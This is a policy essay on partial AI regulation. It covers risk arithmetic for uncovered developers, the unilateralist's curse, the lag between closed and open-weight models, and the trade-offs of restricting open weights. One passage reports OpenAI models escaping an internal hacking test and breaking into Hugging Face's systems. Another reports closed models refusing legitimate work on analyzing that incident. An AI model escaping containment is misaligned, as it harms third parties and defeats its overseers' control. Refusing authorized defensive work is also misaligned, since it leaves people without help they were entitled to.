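A developer outside the regime can cause a disaster itself. It can also draw users and money away from covered developers, which gives them a reason to relax their standards or lobby for weaker rules. In its April 2025 safety framework, for example, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A binding law takes that choice away from the company, though lawmakers can still weaken the law under pressure.

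The following numbers are illustrative. Five developers each carry an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster in any year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%.

Now a law covers four of them and cuts their chances to 0.5% each, while the fifth stays at 2%:

1 − 0.995^4 × 0.98 ≈ 3.9%.

Covering the fifth as well would bring the total down to 2.5%, so the partial regime provides about 80% of the benefit of covering all five. If nothing else changed for ten years, the chance of at least one disaster would still be 33% with four developers covered, compared with 64% without the law and 22% with all five covered.

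Leakage could make the fifth developer more dangerous, perhaps because new customers pay for bigger models that it releases with little testing. The gain disappears when the outsider's yearly chance, q, satisfies

(1 − q) × 0.995^4 = 0.98^5,

which gives q ≈ 7.8%. The outsider would have to become almost four times as dangerous as before. Put another way, the law removed 1.5 percentage points of risk from each of four developers, or 6 points altogether, and about 5.8 of those points would have to reappear at the fifth.

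New outsiders could also cancel the gain. Three more developers with a 2% chance each would bring the total back to 9.6%, even if the original outsider never changed. A regime therefore has to track both how many capable developers are starting up outside it and what the known ones are doing.

### When risks are unequal or shared

Some developers are probably more dangerous than others. Their risks may also have a common cause, such as a flaw in a training method they all use. In every case in the table below, the rules cut the covered developers' own risks by three-quarters but do nothing about a shared flaw.

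| Assumption | No law | Four covered |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, separate risks of 2% | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| Outsider at 6%, the others at 1% | 9.7% | 6.9% |
| Outsider at 0.2%, the others at 2% | 7.9% | 2.2% |
| Each has 1% of its own, plus a shared 1% | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| One shared risk of 2% | 2% | 2% |

The reason a developer is outside the regime makes a difference. A university or volunteer network that lawmakers exempted because its models are weak probably belongs in the third row. A company that moved abroad to avoid safety tests more likely belongs in the second row, because the developers with the most to hide have the most reason to leave.

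When developers share a flaw, the total risk is smaller, but the partial regime is also less useful. In the last row, any one developer can trigger the disaster, so restraining the other four does not reduce the risk. The rules could still help if testing at a covered developer exposed the flaw and the outsider acted on the warning.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, shows that a shared risk also changes a developer's best choice. Two developers each decide whether to start a process in which AI systems design ever better successors. Suppose starting gains a developer 1 unit but does 1.5 units of expected damage to each of them. If the damage adds up, a developer whose rival has already started loses 1.5 by holding back and 2 by joining in, so it does better to hold back. If two processes are no more dangerous than one, joining in loses it only 0.5, so it does better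 to join in.

Conitzer compares this to two neighbors in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. But if neither has lit one, neither wants to be first. A regime for this kind of risk would mainly have to assure each developer that the others are waiting, which it can't do if an outsider clearly won't wait. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two extremes.

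Both conclusions depend on how large the damage is. If the damage is 0.75 units instead of 1.5 and adds up when both developers start, each gains by starting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither started. This is the collective-action problem that binding rules are supposed to solve. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021) makes the related point that cooperation is easier when individual and collective interests coincide.

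Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result for firms that would lose all their future profits in a disaster. Both firms race when the danger is low, only restraint is stable when it is high enough, and either can happen in between. An outsider might therefore hold back without any law if it saw that it was risking its own survival. It could plausibly see loss of control that way, but a publisher can easily survive other people's misuse of its model. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, which an outsider with no reporting duties can do.

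### How much leaks in practice?

Nobody appears to have measured leakage from AI rules, which are still very new, but climate policy has a longer record. Economists define carbon leakage as the rise in emissions outside a regime divided by the fall inside it, so a policy with 100% leakage does not reduce total emissions.

Forecasts made with economic models usually put leakage well below that. Branger and Quirion pooled such forecasts in 2014 and found a typical range of 5% to 25%, with an average of about 14%, for policies without a border tax. Studies of past policies have had mixed but not alarming results. In 2019, Naegele and Zaklan found no evidence that Europe's emissions trading system had caused leakage in manufacturing. In 2015, Aichele and Felbermayr did find an effect from the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission targets for most rich countries. They estimated that the carbon embodied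 in those countries' imports from countries without targets had risen by about 8%.

If 14% of the risk removed in the five-developer example shifted to the outsider, the outsider's yearly risk would rise from 2% to about 2.8%. The total would then be 4.8% instead of 3.9%, which is still half of what it would be without the regime.

AI rules could leak more than this. Moving a steel mill takes years, while a software company can sometimes switch to another model in an afternoon. Europe also protected exposed industries with free emission permits, and permits were cheap for years. Leakage can also happen through prices. When a climate policy reduces demand for oil, oil gets cheaper for everyone else, and if covered developers bought fewer chips, chips could likewise get cheaper for outsiders. Much depends on the rule, since a month of testing gives customers far less reason to leave than a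 ban on the best models.

Some effects make an outsider less of a threat to the regime. When the covered developers slow down, an outsider that learns from their models and papers has less to learn from. An outsider that wins many foreign customers also has business to lose in the regulator's country, which makes the rules easier to enforce against it.

Kyoto's larger problem was that emissions outside the regime grew for reasons unrelated to it. China had no target, and its emissions more than doubled between 1997 and 2012, mostly because its economy was booming. An AI regime with very little leakage could still fail in the same way if a developer outside it became dangerous through its own research and investment.

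The Montreal Protocol shows how a regime can succeed without full membership at the start. In 1987 about two dozen governments agreed to reduce their use of CFCs, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China and India stayed out at first. But the members agreed to stop buying CFCs from nonmembers and later to stop selling to them, so staying out meant losing a growing share of the market. In 1990 members created a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every UN member state belonged.

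The ozone layer can also withstand some cheating, because the damage depends on total emissions. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell, and the episode added to the damage but didn't undo three decades of progress. Much less cheating would be tolerable if a published model helped people make pathogens.

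The Montreal Protocol's trade measures applied to CFCs, which had to cross borders in tanks or refrigerators. Restricting access to chips, cloud services and customers would be a rough equivalent for AI, but a trade ban would do little to stop a publisher that gives its weights away online.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even a careful and well-meaning developer outside the regime can publish something it shouldn't. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several people all want to do good and each can take the same step alone. Some will overestimate the step's benefits by chance, and it takes only one to go ahead. The more people who can act, the more likely it is that one will do so by mistake.

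Suppose that several publishers hold equally dangerous models, and that releasing one would have a true value of −1. Each publisher's estimate is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single publisher then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that release would do good. With N publishers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is

1 − 0.84^N,

which comes to about 50% for four publishers and 75% for eight, roughly the number now releasing models near the frontier.

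The unilateralist's curse is worse when a step can't be undone, as with publishing weights, because other developers' evidence that it was a mistake comes too late. Publishers also face the decision repeatedly, so even if seven hold back in March, the eighth may publish in June.

A cautious publisher can correct for the unilateralist's curse by releasing a model only when it expects more than a small benefit. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the best minimum for the expected benefit is about half a standard deviation when two people can act, and a full standard deviation when four can. This correction is hard to apply because few companies could reliably quantify the value of a release.

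Binding rules help by reducing the number of separate decisions, even when they don't cover everyone. With five independent publishers, the chance of a mistaken release in this example is 58%. If a regulator decides for four of them and is as likely to err as a publisher, only two decisions remain, and the chance falls to 29%. Relying on national laws does recreate the problem between countries, as Bostrom and colleagues warn, because the most optimistic government will allow the release. But three governments deciding for eight publishers would still reduce the chance from 75% to about 40%.

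These figures assume the errors are independent. If all the publishers relied on the same tests, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the curse would be weaker. The opposite problem can arise if each of several governments could veto a release. The most pessimistic would then decide, and the group would block too many good models. Bostrom and colleagues give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example of that bias.

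Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history doesn't clearly favor conformity. Many advances came from people who ignored the majority, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses that concession to defend unilateral action. Bostrom and colleagues reply, in part, that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that past scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons, so the curse could have pushed them closer to the right level of boldness. Neither point settles how bold AI publishers should be, but the historical record is a poor guide to irreversible releases because it consists mostly of cases where people could correct their mistakes.

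### Could partial coverage make things worse?

Critics of partial coverage can argue that it is harmful as well as useless. Suppose the rules slow Google, OpenAI and Anthropic but not a less careful lab abroad. That lab would gain customers, staff and investment. If it took the lead, the most capable model would belong to a developer that nobody supervises. If it then published the model, criminals could use it too, and the covered developers' restraint would have lost them the lead without making anyone safer.

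*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) offers some support for this argument with a model of two countries, one of which starts six months behind and keeps racing. Two of the domestic rules in the model make the leading country's own AI safer but increase the danger to the world. One slows development whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling, and the other makes researchers use an AI model that is some months old. Two other policies, a one-year pause and a limit on the share of computing used for capability research, substantially reduce the danger to the world.

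| Policy in the leading country | Chance of catastrophe worldwide |
|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% |
| Research with older models | 87% |
| 5% of computing for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% |
| Twelve-month pause with safety research | 29% |
| Twelve-month pause by both countries | 27% |

The ceiling and the older-model rule do badly because they slow the leader late, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up. The pause does well partly because about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's ideas. When the leader stops, the follower no longer gets new ideas from it and needs twelve months to catch up instead of six. The pause by both countries is only slightly safer than the pause by the leader alone.

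All these percentages come from an invented scenario. They also assume that the danger ends once the first country reaches AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, perhaps because that country uses it to protect everyone. Without that assumption, most of the benefit can disappear. A two-year pause by both countries leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe if the danger ends with the first arrival, and a 79% chance if the follower finishes its own program. Gan is therefore more useful for showing that a rule's timing and design matter than for predicting what any rule would do.

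The best reply to the critics is that one outsider rarely makes the other developers' precautions worthless. Covered developers still prevent the disasters they would have caused, and in the five-developer example that benefit survives unless about 96% of the danger they remove shifts to the outsider. They also affect what the outsider can do, since it copies their methods and trains on their models' answers. Lawmakers can avoid the kinds of rules that would give the outsider the lead, and they can add members later, as the Montreal Protocol did.

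Abandoning the regime because one developer is outside it would also have drawbacks. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when countries drop their rules to stay competitive, they set off a race to the bottom and leave governments "blind to proliferating risk". Without reporting duties at home, for example, a government would know less about its own companies' models and have less to compare a foreign model with. It would also have a weaker case for asking another country to restrain its developers.

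This reply is convincing for accidents inside a company and for most hacking, where defenders can offset some of the damage, but much less so for pathogens. If an outsider is about to publish a model that gives amateurs serious help making them, the covered developers' caution delays that help only until the model is published.

The two sides disagree mainly about facts that governments could investigate. They dispute whether outsiders could reach dangerous capabilities without help from the covered developers. Gan infers the 81% figure from assumptions rather than measuring it, so a careful study of how much Chinese labs gain from American models would be valuable. They also dispute how many users and investors leave when a rule takes effect, which regulators could track in Europe now that the AI Act's penalties apply. Finally, governments could test whether models from different developers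 fail in the same ways, since shared failures would make partial coverage much less useful.

The hardest fact to establish is whether one published model would be enough to cause a catastrophe. An amateur may still need materials, laboratory skill and luck that no model can supply. If so, each further release adds some danger, and it helps if most publishers hold back. But if a model removes the last serious obstacle, the publisher outside the regime matters more than all those inside it.

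## How much time does the gap between closed and open models buy?

At the end of 2026, open models trail closed ones by roughly two to seven months, depending on the skill and how researchers measure it. That is enough time to fix a browser that updates itself, but not to replace old hospital equipment or prepare for a new pathogen. Slowing the leading developers wouldn't by itself give outsiders dangerous abilities any sooner, but it could leave less warning unless the people defending computers and public health get early access to those developers' models.

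### Current estimates

For all the main estimates, researchers take an open-weight model, find the first closed model that scored as well on the same tests, and count the time between the two. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. It counts only closed models that the public could use.

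*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) measures the gap with Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. A near tie counts as catching up. A stricter test requires the open model to score higher.

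*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) measures the gap using a version of that index limited to cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran itself in July, using 70 short hacking tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks. One of the simulated attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

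| Estimate | Skill and open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | General, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | General, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Edwards and Emberson, January to May | General, best model each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Lee and Barry, October | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on network attacks |

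The lag on the day the weights come out matters most to defenders. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, a closed Anthropic model released 64 days earlier, so defenders had about two months to prepare for that level of ability. The table shows 93 days because it also counts the 29 days that had passed since the weights came out. Raschka's other release-day figures are 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo.

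These numbers show no clear trend, and other measurements have moved in opposite directions. The lag AISI measures for hacking was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and has since shrunk. The general lag Epoch AI measures grew slightly, from an average of three months between 2023 and late 2025 to four in early 2026.

The lag also depends on which developers the rules don't bind. Ergo's six months are irrelevant to an American law, because Amazon has to obey it. Moonshot doesn't have to, so the shorter figure applies. Decentralized networks are much further behind. Covenant-72B, finished in March 2026, was about as good as a 2023 Meta model that had trailed the closed models of its day, which puts the network about three years behind.

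### Why the real gap may be longer or shorter

Public benchmarks probably understate the gap. Developers can train toward tests whose questions are public, and Edwards and Emberson think open-weight developers may do this more aggressively. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lagged by 8 to 10 months on eight private benchmarks, but by only 4 to 6 months on nine public ones.

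Old tests also become less able to distinguish between models. On a set of benchmarks that SemiAnalysis used, the open model Llama 2 scored 40 and the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76. By December 2024, the open DeepSeek V3 scored 94 and the closed GPT-4o scored 96, leaving little room for a difference to show. Closed developers also keep some of their strongest models private, so an ability may exist for months before anyone outside can measure it, and that extra time helps defenders only if the developer tells them about the ability.

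Other features of the tests make the gap look too large. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, but a determined attacker would. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, they switched off the closed models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. Open models are also cheaper. One attempt at AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

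An average can also hide a large gap in the skill that matters. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index. But on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never managed to run an attacker's own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven of ten.

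Copying a closed model's answers lets a follower skip much of the costly trial and error behind them, which shortens the lag and could explain part of this pattern. Researchers at the company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was illegally copied from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in this way, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). They had no proof, and Z.ai didn't respond to Axios.

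The Decoder suggests that copying may explain why K3 is weak on the hardest hacking tasks. This is plausible because a copier can learn only from the answers it gets, and closed models refuse many hacking requests. If so, good safeguards on closed models both stop some direct misuse and keep the most dangerous skills out of the copies for longer.

### Why leaders get there first

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) why a lag should exist. As training gets cheaper, more developers can afford to train a model of a given standard (the access effect). But the developers who spend the most also get more from their spending and reach abilities that no model had before (the performance effect). A dangerous ability should therefore appear first at a few rich companies and reach everyone else later.

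A rough calculation suggests how much later. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, the rate cited earlier. A follower has a fraction f of the leader's computing and expands it fivefold a year, as developers at the frontier have. It reaches the leader's current level after

ln(1/f) ÷ ln(3 × 5) years.

A follower with a third of the leader's computing power needs about five months to match the leader's model, and one with a tenth needs about ten months. The five-month figure is close to the measured lags, although the formula ignores copying and assumes that everyone learns better methods at the same time.

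Publishing weights shortens this process because only one follower has to pay for the training. Running a model as big as Kimi K3.1 Pro still takes a lot of hardware, so there is a second interval before a home computer can run a model with the same ability. A 2025 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that this happens within a year of the ability first appearing at the frontier. Until then, governments can still act through cloud companies.

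Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time before an ability spreads an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that keeping dangerous AI away from every bad actor is unrealistic and would require authoritarian controls. She thinks governments would do better to assume that an ability will spread and use the buffer to prepare.

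In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly want society to reduce the harm that a given AI ability does once it has spread. They want this to complement controls on developers, which get harder to apply as the number of developers grows and also block useful applications.

If Toner is right, rules that never reach Moonshot can still be useful. A government that required the leading developers to test and report on their models would learn what open models are likely to be able to do a few months later, though it would then have to act on that warning.

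### What defenders have to do in that time

In cybersecurity, defenders need access to the new closed model, and then have to find the flaws it can exploit, write fixes and get users to install them. The last step is often the slowest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that finding and fixing a flaw takes 30 days, and that half of the machines still unprotected install the fix every 60 days after that. If an equally capable open model comes out after 64 days, about 68% of the machines are still unprotected, compared with 14% if it comes out after 200 days.

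Fixes can also help attackers. Software developers often publish a fix before it reaches users, and anyone who compares the old and new code can find the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

The attack was a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. The model built it without human input, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The team worked offline in a sealed test environment and couldn't repeat the result with Chrome. Criminals would also have to lure people to the page. But the experiment shows that finding flaws faster isn't enough if fixes take weeks to reach users.

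Developers should be able to secure browsers and cloud services within months because they can update them centrally. Many routers and hospital devices rarely or never get updates, so defenders may need years to replace them or isolate them from the internet. Preparing for a pathogen is slower still. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could tighten their checks on orders within months, but vaccines, better ventilation and stocks of protective equipment take much longer. A buffer of two to seven months therefore helps most with hacking, where defenders already have the most options.

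In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, called on organizations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think they can keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users.

### Have open models done serious harm?

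Open models have contributed to real attacks, but there is little public evidence that they have enabled a catastrophe people couldn't have caused without them. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop reported that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but of the same kinds, and the agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

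This is the best official evidence that open models are helping criminals, but it doesn't show how much of the rise is due to them, because some attackers would presumably have bought resold access if no open model had been available. Reports of individual attacks also leave the role of open models unclear. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) says researchers found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An open-source agent can run on a closed model, so that description doesn't show what published weights contributed.

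Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's Mythos, a closed model known for its hacking ability, had come out with open weights in April. He judged that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its weights came out. Then a surge of disclosures of serious software flaws, known as "Black October", strained the people who respond to attacks.

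Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by the argument, though nervously, and concedes that "fine" understates the turbulence for anyone who wasn't expecting any. The test may also have come too early, because GLM-5.3 was still five points below the April preview of Mythos on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, and attackers need time to learn how to use a new tool.

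The best evidence for biology is a randomized trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues had 153 novices work in a real laboratory on tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the other group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

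The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn novices into competent virologists. It didn't test trained biologists, who might gain more from the same advice, or whether AI helps someone choose a pathogen, get materials or plan an attack. Its results are also becoming dated. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model in December 2026 was as good as closed models from September, which were more than a year newer than those in the trial.

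Newer open models do help with dangerous tasks. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. It is still unknown how much that help would improve a novice's laboratory work. Repeating the trial with a current open model would be one of the most useful things a government could fund.

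The lag between closed and open models leaves no time to prepare for harms that don't require frontier abilities, such as the synthetic child sexual abuse material that people make with modified image generators.

### What happens if the leaders slow down

Suppose that without any rules, a leading company would develop a dangerous hacking ability on January 1, and an open-weight publisher would match it on July 1. A new rule delays the leader by three months, to April 1. If the publisher does its own research, it still reaches that ability on July 1, so the lag shrinks from six months to three. Defenders then have the leader's model for half as long before the open model arrives.

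If the publisher depends on copying the leader, it might not reach the same capability until October 1. The lag would still be six months, but it would start later, so slowing the leader would be a clear gain. In the worst case, leakage would fund faster work at the publisher, which could bring its date forward.

Which step the rule delays matters a lot. If the leader still finishes its model on January 1 but has to wait until April to sell it, the government can give software companies access in the meantime. Those companies would keep their full six months even against an independent publisher, and a copier would have to wait until April for answers to train on. A rule that slows the research lacks this advantage, but it gives people more time to learn how to control the leader's model.

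A long slowdown could eventually let the follower take the lead. Suppose both developers normally advance at the same speed, with the follower L months behind. The leader slows to a fraction s of its usual speed, and a share d of the follower's progress depends on the leader's. The follower draws level after

L ÷ [(1 − s) × (1 − d)] months.

With a lag of four months, this gives:

| | Independent follower | Half dependent | 80% dependent |
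|---|---|---|---|
| Leader at half speed | 8 months | 16 months | 40 months |
| Leader stops | 4 months | 8 months | 20 months |

How much followers depend on leaders therefore matters more than whether the lag is three months or six. This dependence would probably fall during a long slowdown, as followers ran out of things to copy and did more of their own research, so the larger estimates are optimistic.

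Speeding up the leading developers might give defenders more time, but it would also bring forward the leaders' own dangerous abilities, and those of outsiders if they copy the leaders. A covered developer's lead is more useful if the government uses it to get fixes installed, which requires a deadline and someone responsible for meeting it.

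## What would be lost by restricting open weights?

There is fairly good evidence that a broad ban on open weights would stop outside researchers from studying how new models work and make many users pay more for AI. There is less evidence that open weights help people defend computer systems, and the claim that they spread power more widely is mostly assertion. Compulsory testing could preserve many of the benefits if it exempted weaker models. But a model that is dangerous without its safeguards would fail the tests, and its developer could not publish it until someone invented safeguards that users can't remove.

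### Research on how models work

Researchers can usually only send text to a closed model and read its answers. With the weights, they can also see how likely the model was to give any other answer and record its internal activity. According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), this access is enough to answer many questions about how a model works. Studying the effects of training data often also requires the data or earlier versions of the model, which most open-weight publishers keep private.

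*Modelpedia* (2026), a catalog of findings from papers at a major machine-learning conference, has almost no findings about closed models that come from changing something in the model to see what happens. Developers of closed models can run such experiments themselves, but outsiders can't repeat them.

Open models are also common in science generally. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million papers and found about 157,000 that used language models in their research. Among the 2026 papers that relied on a single family of models, 44% used an open-weight one, and Chinese families accounted for 60.5% of that use. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden White House adviser, said that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

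A rule limited to the largest models would affect far fewer papers. Only 19 of the 16,125 papers from 2026 that used a single model family used Moonshot's Kimi models, although Kimi appeared in 4.8% of papers that used several families. The loss to safety researchers might still be important, because dangerous behavior could appear first in models of that size. *Position* (2025) proposes a partial remedy that would require frontier developers to publish, after a delay, a much smaller model trained on the same data with the same objectives.

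### Private data and lower prices

An organization that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send confidential data to anyone. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that it and others use open models for material that can't leave their systems, and for work where a regulator or court may want an audit trail. It gives no figures for how common this is. An organization that runs a model privately also becomes responsible for monitoring it and fixing its flaws.

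*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) compared nine models on decisions about cancer treatment. The full evaluation cost $2.07 with the open-weight GLM-5 and $38.60 with GPT-5.5, which did no better than cheaper models in the study. Those prices were for access over the internet, so a hospital that wanted to keep its data in-house would have to pay for hardware instead.

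Publishing weights can lower prices because any company with enough chips can sell access to the same model. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that OpenAI charged about 27 times as much for o1-preview. But the savings from open weights can be much smaller. Kimi K3 launched at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot's license for K3 may also limit competition, because large hosting companies need a separate agreement to sell access.

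Many customers are willing to pay more for closed models. *State of AI* (2026) studied usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, and found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. Customers used open models for large volumes of cheaper work and closed ones for more valuable tasks, so a ban on open weights would probably hurt users with a lot of routine work most.

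### Independence from foreign suppliers

The best evidence that open weights protect users from losing access to a model is the 19 days in June 2026 when an American order cut off Fable's customers around the world. A company that had downloaded an equivalent model could have kept working.

Europe has particular reason to worry, since it has 5% to 6% of the world's AI computing capacity, while the United States has roughly 75%. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* warns that adopting Chinese open models uncritically would replace one dependence with another. The new dependence would be weaker in one respect, because Beijing can't switch off a downloaded model, though it could block the release of the next one.

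American restrictions could increase China's share of the open models people use. Chinese models made up 41% of open-weight downloads from Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models (林, 2026, *抗衡中國開源AI影響力 美國擬推「安全港」促模型穩定釋出*). If Amazon had to withhold its models while Moonshot kept publishing, foreign users would have fewer American alternatives and the world would be little safer.

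### Help for defenders

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate with Claude Opus and Fable, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analyzing an attack like launching one. The staff then used a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which helped them work out what had happened, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026).

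Open models can also be good enough for such work. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compared 26 models on a security benchmark based on threat intelligence. Under the benchmark's usual limits, the open-weight Kimi K3 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.01 points, well within the margin of error.

The Hugging Face case is evidence, but it is one incident, and closed developers could solve the problem another way, by giving vetted defenders versions that refuse less. Mishcon de Reya, which reports that commercial models regularly refuse authorized security testing, also favors tiered access with accountability. But defenders would then depend on the developer's approval, which might not come quickly enough during an attack.

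### Less concentration of power

People use the freedom to modify open models. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's models and 140,000 of Meta's, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). The article warns of "digital feudalism" if everyone has to rent the best AI from a few companies, but these counts don't show that those companies have lost any power.

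However, Taboga reports that use of closed models kept growing after R1 came out, and argues that open weights shift profits within the industry instead of eliminating them. Large companies still have the customers and the computing power. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions to Kimi K3 because it couldn't meet demand. Open weights give customers an alternative if a closed supplier raises prices or cuts them off, but nobody appears to have measured how much that restrains the supplier.

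### The dispute of summer 2026

The benefits of open weights became a political issue in July, after Kimi K3's launch led American officials to threaten sanctions. In a letter dated July 24, industry signatories asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". ComplexDiscovery reported that the letter had 25 signatories at first, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) put the number at 235 by August 2.

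| Party | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Signed and promoted the letter | Sells chips to people who run their own models |
| Microsoft | Signed, organized and hosts the letter | Sells cloud computing for open models, but has invested in OpenAI |
| Meta and Mistral | Signed | Publish open-weight models |
| OpenAI and Google | Signed after first staying out | Sell closed flagship models and publish other models |
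| Anthropic | Did not sign | Sells closed models and competes with cheaper open ones |

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) claims nearly all the benefits above but provides no data. It draws mainly on the history of open-source software. The economic case for that software is strong. The Centre for Future Generations cites a European Commission study estimating that about €1 billion of company investment in 2018 produced €65 billion to €95 billion of economic benefit. But programmers can read and repair source code in a way they can't with a list of weights, so the estimate is weak evidence about the value of open models.

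The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They accept testing, but want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for software that its maker can fix or withdraw, but publishers can't withdraw weights once they are released, so it may be too late to act by the time someone demonstrates the harm.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further in a post sharing the letter. He wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity" and that the world needs both open and closed frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026). Nvidia also started an alliance of about 35 organizations to work on security with open models.

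Three days after the letter, Amodei replied for Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, which it could do without publishing anything. His second was the misuse of open models. A ban on American companies using Chinese models would address neither fear, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

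Amodei instead proposed three measures:

- **Chip controls.** The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- **Action against large-scale copying.** Training on a stronger model's answers takes much less computing than starting from scratch, so it partly defeats the chip controls.
- **Compulsory testing.** All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, would have to go through testing for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models, including those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

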